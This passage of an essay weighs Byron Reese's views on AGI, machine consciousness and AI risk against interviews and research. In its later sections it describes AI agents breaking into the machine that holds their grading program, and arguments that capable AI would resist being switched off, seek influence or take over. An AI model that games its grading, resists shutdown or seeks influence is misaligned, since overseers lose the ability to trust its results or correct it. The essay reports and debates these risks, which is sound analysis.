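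One of his predictions looks better. He said that if AGI is possible, we will have to evolve it, because we can't engineer what we don't understand. Developers of language models run a training process that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to reduce errors, rather than writing the rules that produce the answers. They then study the result to find out how it works. This is closer to what Reese meant by evolving than to what he meant by engineering, but it is also machine learning, the method he had ruled out.

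By late 2026 the tasks were much harder than the trout example. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by the evaluator METR (November 2026), measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025, models could complete tasks of about an hour half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours at the same success rate, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software.

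Mathematics bears more directly on Reese's absent-minded driver, because proving an open problem requires something that nobody has written down. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal model had found, with no human input, the core of a surprisingly fast method for a central problem in logic. The method refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson described AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI had released a month after the 3-SAT result. That problem, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Either creative work doesn't require consciousness, or some machines are already conscious. Reese's suggestion about the driver can hold only if some machines are already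 conscious, a conclusion he would like even less.

The abilities of recent AI models don't make them AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. No model completed any task to the standard Epoch expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

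Reese could reasonably cite this as evidence that something is still missing. The missing element seems to be judgment about what matters, and there is no particular reason to think that a lack of feeling explains its absence. Employees with strong feelings also settle for their first attempt. No one has refuted the claim itself that AGI is impossible, and only achieving AGI could. But Reese's reasons for doubt mostly concerned particular abilities, and machines acquired those abilities before anyone explained how the brain works.

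### Reese after ChatGPT

Reese admires language models. On the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Reese and Hurt (2023) placed them in a four-billion-year history of stored information that runs from DNA through brains, writing and printing to the internet. They described the models as an attempt to combine all human knowledge in a single source, and conceded that reliable answers were "the promise" and "not yet the reality". The article is about what the models contain and doesn't discuss whether they think. ChatGPT fitted a view Reese had already expressed in 2018, when he called AI "a collective memory of the planet".

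His doubts about AGI became firmer. "I don't believe that general intelligence is possible," he told Dawson in *Byron Reese on the human superorganism, collective intelligence, saving humanity*. Five years earlier, he had declined to say this. He thought people have something emergent, not necessarily spiritual, that can't be reproduced in a chip factory. He called this an intuition and said he could be wrong. We have found no later statement from him on the subject, so we don't know what he makes of the proofs of 2026.

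The appeal to emergence fits badly with the rest of that interview. Reese returned there to the superorganism of *We Are Agora*, saying that hives and cities have abilities that no single bee or person has, and that the process may continue at every higher level. He accepts emergence in hives and cities but not in computers, so he needs a reason for the difference. The obvious candidate is that bees and people are alive.

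### Can anyone test for consciousness?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who wasn't writing about Reese, defends a detailed version of that answer in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He argues that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms that have to keep themselves alive, and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. This would support Reese's view of conscious machines but not his view of AGI, because Seth also argues that intelligence and consciousness are different and that more of one needn't bring the other.

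Other researchers accept computationalism as a working assumption and look for signs of consciousness inside the machine. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses scientific theories of human consciousness to derive features that a conscious system should have. For example, global workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialized processes and a workspace of limited capacity, and that information in the workspace is available to all of them. An assessor can check whether an AI system has such a workspace. The more indicators a system satisfies, across more theories, the stronger the case that it is conscious. A 2023 version of this work listed 14 indicators and concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one.

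An advantage of the method is that it doesn't rely on anything a chatbot says. Its weakness is its starting assumption. If Seth is right, a system could satisfy all 14 indicators and feel nothing, and Reese could fairly say that his old question about what people are is relevant again.

Cameron Berg, research director at AE Studio, studies what language models report about themselves, and discussed this work in The Cognitive Revolution episode *More Truthful AIs Report Conscious Experience*. In the paper, *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt prompted models from several companies to keep attending to their own processing, then asked what, if anything, the experience was like. The models usually described an experience, which they rarely did after the control prompts. The researchers also adjusted internal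 features of one model that are associated with deception and role-play. Claims of experience became more common when these features were turned down and rarer when they were turned up.

This is the opposite of what you'd expect if the model were simply acting a part. But language models learn from a huge amount of writing by people who do have experiences, and developers often train them to deny having any. Turning down the deception features may only have weakened that trained denial, so that the model went back to talking like the people whose writing it learned from. Berg and his co-authors say their results are not direct evidence of consciousness.

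## Did Reese underrate the dangers of AI?

A machine that feels nothing could still do great harm, so we can't judge how worried to be from doubts about machine consciousness. Reese isn't very worried. He calls himself a techno-optimist, meaning someone who expects technology to solve more problems than it creates, so the label is a criticism only if his optimism rests on a mistake. He may have underestimated the chance of a catastrophe, accepted that there was a small chance but given it too little weight considering how bad the catastrophe would be, or been reassured by a historical pattern that AI won't follow.

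Reese did address the dangers of AI in *The Fourth Age*, since the Times reviewer came away from it with a vivid sense of possible doom. But AI safety writers have mostly ignored him. No criticism of Reese by name has turned up on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where they often argue. The known objections to his views came from people he talked to on podcasts.

### Ten thousand years of progress

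Reese explained his optimism to Seedcamp in 2018. He said that about 70,000 years ago, humanity was down to perhaps a thousand breeding pairs, and one famine or epidemic could have wiped it out. People later learned to farm, and 90% of them worked at it until technology cut that share to 2% in the West. Reese argued that technology multiplies what people can do, with no upper limit that he knows of. He believes more people want to build than to destroy, and concludes that we use technology for good on net, "always, without fail".

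One of the hosts asked Reese whether he put the chance that AI would be good for us at, say, 90%, or thought the situation was precarious. Reese gave no number, but said it was hard to find a technology that had magnified people's abilities and been bad for us. He added that anyone who objects to AI making everybody smarter should want us all to wake up tomorrow with ten fewer IQ points.

That is a good answer to someone who thinks knowledge is bad, but people usually worry about what the machines will do, or what the worst people will do with them. Reese's multiplier applies to destroyers as well as builders. A thousand builders can outweigh one destroyer only if they can repair the damage, and they can't repair the damage from a bad enough pandemic. Reese seems to have recognized this danger. According to the summary of The Disruptors' *Byron Reese*, a 2020 replay, he was "a little worried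 about the prospect of bioterrorism".

Seedcamp's hosts made nearly the same objection. They suggested that technology was making the good better and the bad worse, and that one could only hope the bad wouldn't cause something irreversible. Reese replied that he wouldn't defend every use of technology, but that more people use the internet for good than for evil. His answer was about how most people use technology, so it didn't address the hosts' worry about irreversible harm.

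He also argued that if we were more evil than good, we would never have survived. But any species able to look back on its history has survived so far, however lucky it was. Our own record is not reassuring, since we once came within one famine of extinction.

The history looks even worse for other animals. Reese expects that in 50 years people will eat meat grown in laboratories and feel collective shame about how we treat farm animals now. Technology multiplied our power over chickens, and they suffered for it even though hardly anyone wished them harm. If machines become far more capable than people, our position may be more like the chickens' than the farmers'. The comparison isn't exact because, unlike the chickens, we get to design the machines that might have power over us.

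### One chance, and insurance

A year earlier, Nick Bostrom had told Reese how difficult that design problem might be. In the interview, which Gigaom published in 2017, Reese listed three worries that he attributed to other people about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task. People might misuse it deliberately, they might misuse it by accident, or it might develop a will of its own and goals contrary to ours. Reese asked which of these worries Bostrom shared.

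Bostrom saw challenges in all three, but said the machine's goals come first. It hardly matters who is entitled to decide what a superintelligence should do until developers can solve alignment, the problem of getting it to do what they intend. A programmer can define success in chess exactly, as one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss, but nobody knows how to write such a definition of happiness or justice. Bostrom thought developers would need a solution by the time they knew how to make machines truly smart.

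People usually learn safety from accidents, as when car crashes led to seat belts. Bostrom argued that this doesn't work for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, because "you really only get one chance". This is the best reply anyone gave Reese in person to his argument from history, because ten thousand years of recovering from mistakes is good evidence only about mistakes people can recover from.

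Reese asked Bostrom whether the danger was unlikely but worth attention because the stakes were high, or very likely. "Somewhere in between," Bostrom said. He thought it likely enough to justify devoting some funding and talented people to it, "if nothing else as an insurance policy", and said the case for doing so didn't depend much on the exact probability.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that the chance of extinction is *p* and that research removes a fraction *r* of it. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

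*p* × *r* × 8 billion.

If both *p* and *r* are 1%, the answer is 800,000. If *p* is a hundred times smaller, it is still 8,000, which would be well worth the work of a few hundred researchers. The weak point is *r*, because nobody in 2017 knew what AGI would look like, and research on the wrong kind of machine might have achieved nothing. Reese was well placed to make this objection, since he thought we didn't understand even our own intelligence, but he instead asked whether there was any precedent for rethinking society on this scale. Bostrom offered nuclear weapons as a distant parallel, and Reese moved on to whether researchers were on the right path to AGI.

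Reese later gave a good argument for insurance while trying to explain fear away. He told Seedcamp that it was much better for our ancestors to mistake a rock for a bear than a bear for a rock, and that we have inherited a bias toward fear from them. But if running takes a minute and staying may get you killed, you should run even when there is only a 5% chance of a bear. To show that caution about AI is a mistake, Reese would need to show that the precautions are too burdensome, which he didn't try to do.

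Reese did name one way everything could go wrong, which was people losing faith in the future. "I think pessimism is what will get us all killed," he said, because nobody polishes the brass on a sinking ship. This criticism is fair to people who have given up, but not to Bostrom, who told Reese that research groups were already forming to work on alignment. Reese praises people who say that somebody needs to solve a problem and then do it themselves, as these researchers were doing. Bostrom also hopes for more than Reese does. He ended the interview by imagining descendants who live in bliss for billions of years.

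Seedcamp's hosts asked Reese how AI systems could share our social instincts without depending on one another as we do, and he largely accepted that this was a problem. He said we would have to take great care in giving them an ethical code, which would be hard because people's own codes are full of exceptions. He took some comfort in principles that almost everybody accepts, such as that life is better than death. But accepting that principle doesn't settle whether a doctor should keep a dying patient on a ventilator.

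### Barrat and Yampolskiy

Reese also interviewed two people more pessimistic than Bostrom: James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote *Our Final Invention* (2013), and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. According to the summaries on Voices in AI, Barrat discussed jobs and human versus artificial intelligence. Yampolskiy came on twice, first to discuss jobs, consciousness and "Intellectology", his proposed field of study, and then to discuss the nature of intelligence. No transcripts have been found, so it is unknown what Reese said to them about extinction, if anything. Both men have made their arguments elsewhere.

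In his book, Barrat argues that a sufficiently capable machine, even one that hates no one, will try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026) recalls his warning in 2014 that AI could surpass human intelligence within a decade. It hadn't done so by 2024, at least not in every area, but his estimate was closer than those of people who expected it to take centuries.

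Yampolskiy thinks nobody could control a superintelligence. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said control would require a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however advanced AI becomes and whoever attacks it. He wants a permanent ban rather than a pause.

If the chance of a fatal slip is *q* each year, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1%, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting a century, and with *q* at 0.1%, about 90%. Any constant risk is eventually fatal, but the risk may not be constant. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. Yampolskiy therefore needs to show that safety can't improve faster than the danger grows, and the complexity of software doesn't prove that. A permanent ban would also give up most of the benefits Bostrom hopes for, so justifying it takes much stronger evidence than justifying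 an insurance policy.

### Will the line continue?

Reese said in Ruh Global's *Transcript for Episode 113* (2018) that he began his book after noticing how widely experts disagreed about AI. He traced their disagreements to beliefs about what the universe, people and the self are. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by contrast, Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini argue that disagreement about whether AGI will transform society stems largely from different views of how technology changes over time. They focus on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what path technological development follows.

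Reese asks his readers about the first of these at length, but his three big questions leave out the other two, even though his optimism depends on them. A reader could finish the philosophical chapters having thought carefully about the soul but not about whether progress will continue.

He also falls between the two camps that Fisher and Severini describe. "Transformationalists" expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics" doubt it. Reese ranks AI with fire and agriculture but doubts that AGI is possible. According to the Voices in AI podcast's own description, optimists and pessimists agree that AI will be transformative. So Reese expects enormous benefits from AI as a tool but dismisses the danger of AI becoming more than a tool. His position is consistent if AGI is impossible, but otherwise it leaves out the largest risk.

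Fisher and Severini set aside whether AGI would help or harm us, but their examples should trouble both optimists and pessimists. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams used the doubling of coal extraction to derive a "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but thinks the succession of technologies keeps total progress exponential. Bostrom is more careful, and says a posthuman future depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. People who fear superintelligence also extrapolate from trends. Reese extrapolates from the trend in human welfare, and doesn't say what could change it.

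Reese knew that trends can break. He reminded Seedcamp that people once expected horse manure to make London impassable, until the car came along, and said that "everything's a straight-line, until one day it isn't". He also warned that AI relies on the future being like the past, so a system trained on ten-year-old photographs of cell phones will fail on today's. His own forecast has the same weakness, because it extrapolates from fire, plows and steam engines. Those never worked toward a goal or looked for ways around an obstacle, and advanced AI may do both. Narayanan, also an optimist, at least excludes a sudden break such as self-improving AI from his argument.

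The hosts raised with Reese the possibility that AI might improve itself so quickly that people would have to prepare beforehand. He called this "reasoning from fictional evidence" and said that the only real evidence for it was movies. Nobody had seen it happen as of 2018, but the mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965, without relying on any film, that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Reese had made a similar point at the start of the interview, when he said that a machine able to reason could be a game changer if its ability then kept doubling.

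### Harm without feeling

Reese said AI is "not a scary technology" because it only studies the past, looks for patterns and projects them forward. He also said machines have no empathy and can only fake it. If he is right, their lack of empathy is a reason to be more careful about giving them power.

In a hypothetical case, a company tests a group of AI agents on a difficult task and has a program grade the results. Training has rewarded the agents for high grades, and nobody thought to penalize them for finding out how the grading works. Partway through the test, they break into the computer that holds the grading program.

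This is a modest example of the third danger on Reese's list. The agents pursued an aim that their makers didn't intend, and METR could establish what they did without knowing whether they felt anything. But people survived the incident, studied it and can now take precautions, so it also fits Reese's view that we learn by trial and error. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". That is reassuring only if enough warnings come before a failure too large to recover from.

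Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, takes the possibility of an AI takeover seriously. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that training rewards whatever developers can measure, which may differ from what people want. He also thought training could produce systems that seek influence, since such systems would perform well in training to gain it. The imagined agents fit the first half of this argument, but breaking into a grading program is much less serious than taking over the world.

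Other researchers think such fears are overblown. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer. They have a stake in the matter because they work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work and that critics say will help destroy the world. Reese made nearly the same complaint in 2018, when he said the story of runaway AI was so far from the facts that you couldn't rebut it.

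The complaint is weaker against Christiano. If he is right about training, models should game their grading more as they become more capable, and researchers can check whether they do. The risk of a takeover is harder to test. Years without a takeover could mean that the risk was low, that people were lucky, or that they listened to the warning.

### Reese on risk since 2023

In *Why We are Like Bees, and Why it Really, Really Matters*, an episode of the podcast Unpacking the Digital Shelf about *We Are Agora*, the host mentions that Reese had been on the show about two months earlier to discuss AI's "possibilities and risks". By the end of 2023, Reese had gone from doubting that AGI is possible to disbelieving it. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to fear a superintelligence with its own goals, but as much reason as before to fear people who misuse ordinary AI.

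No dated statement by Reese about catastrophic risk has turned up since 2018. If his intuition about AGI is wrong, the only plan in his 2018 argument is to give the machines a good ethical code, which he thought would be very hard.
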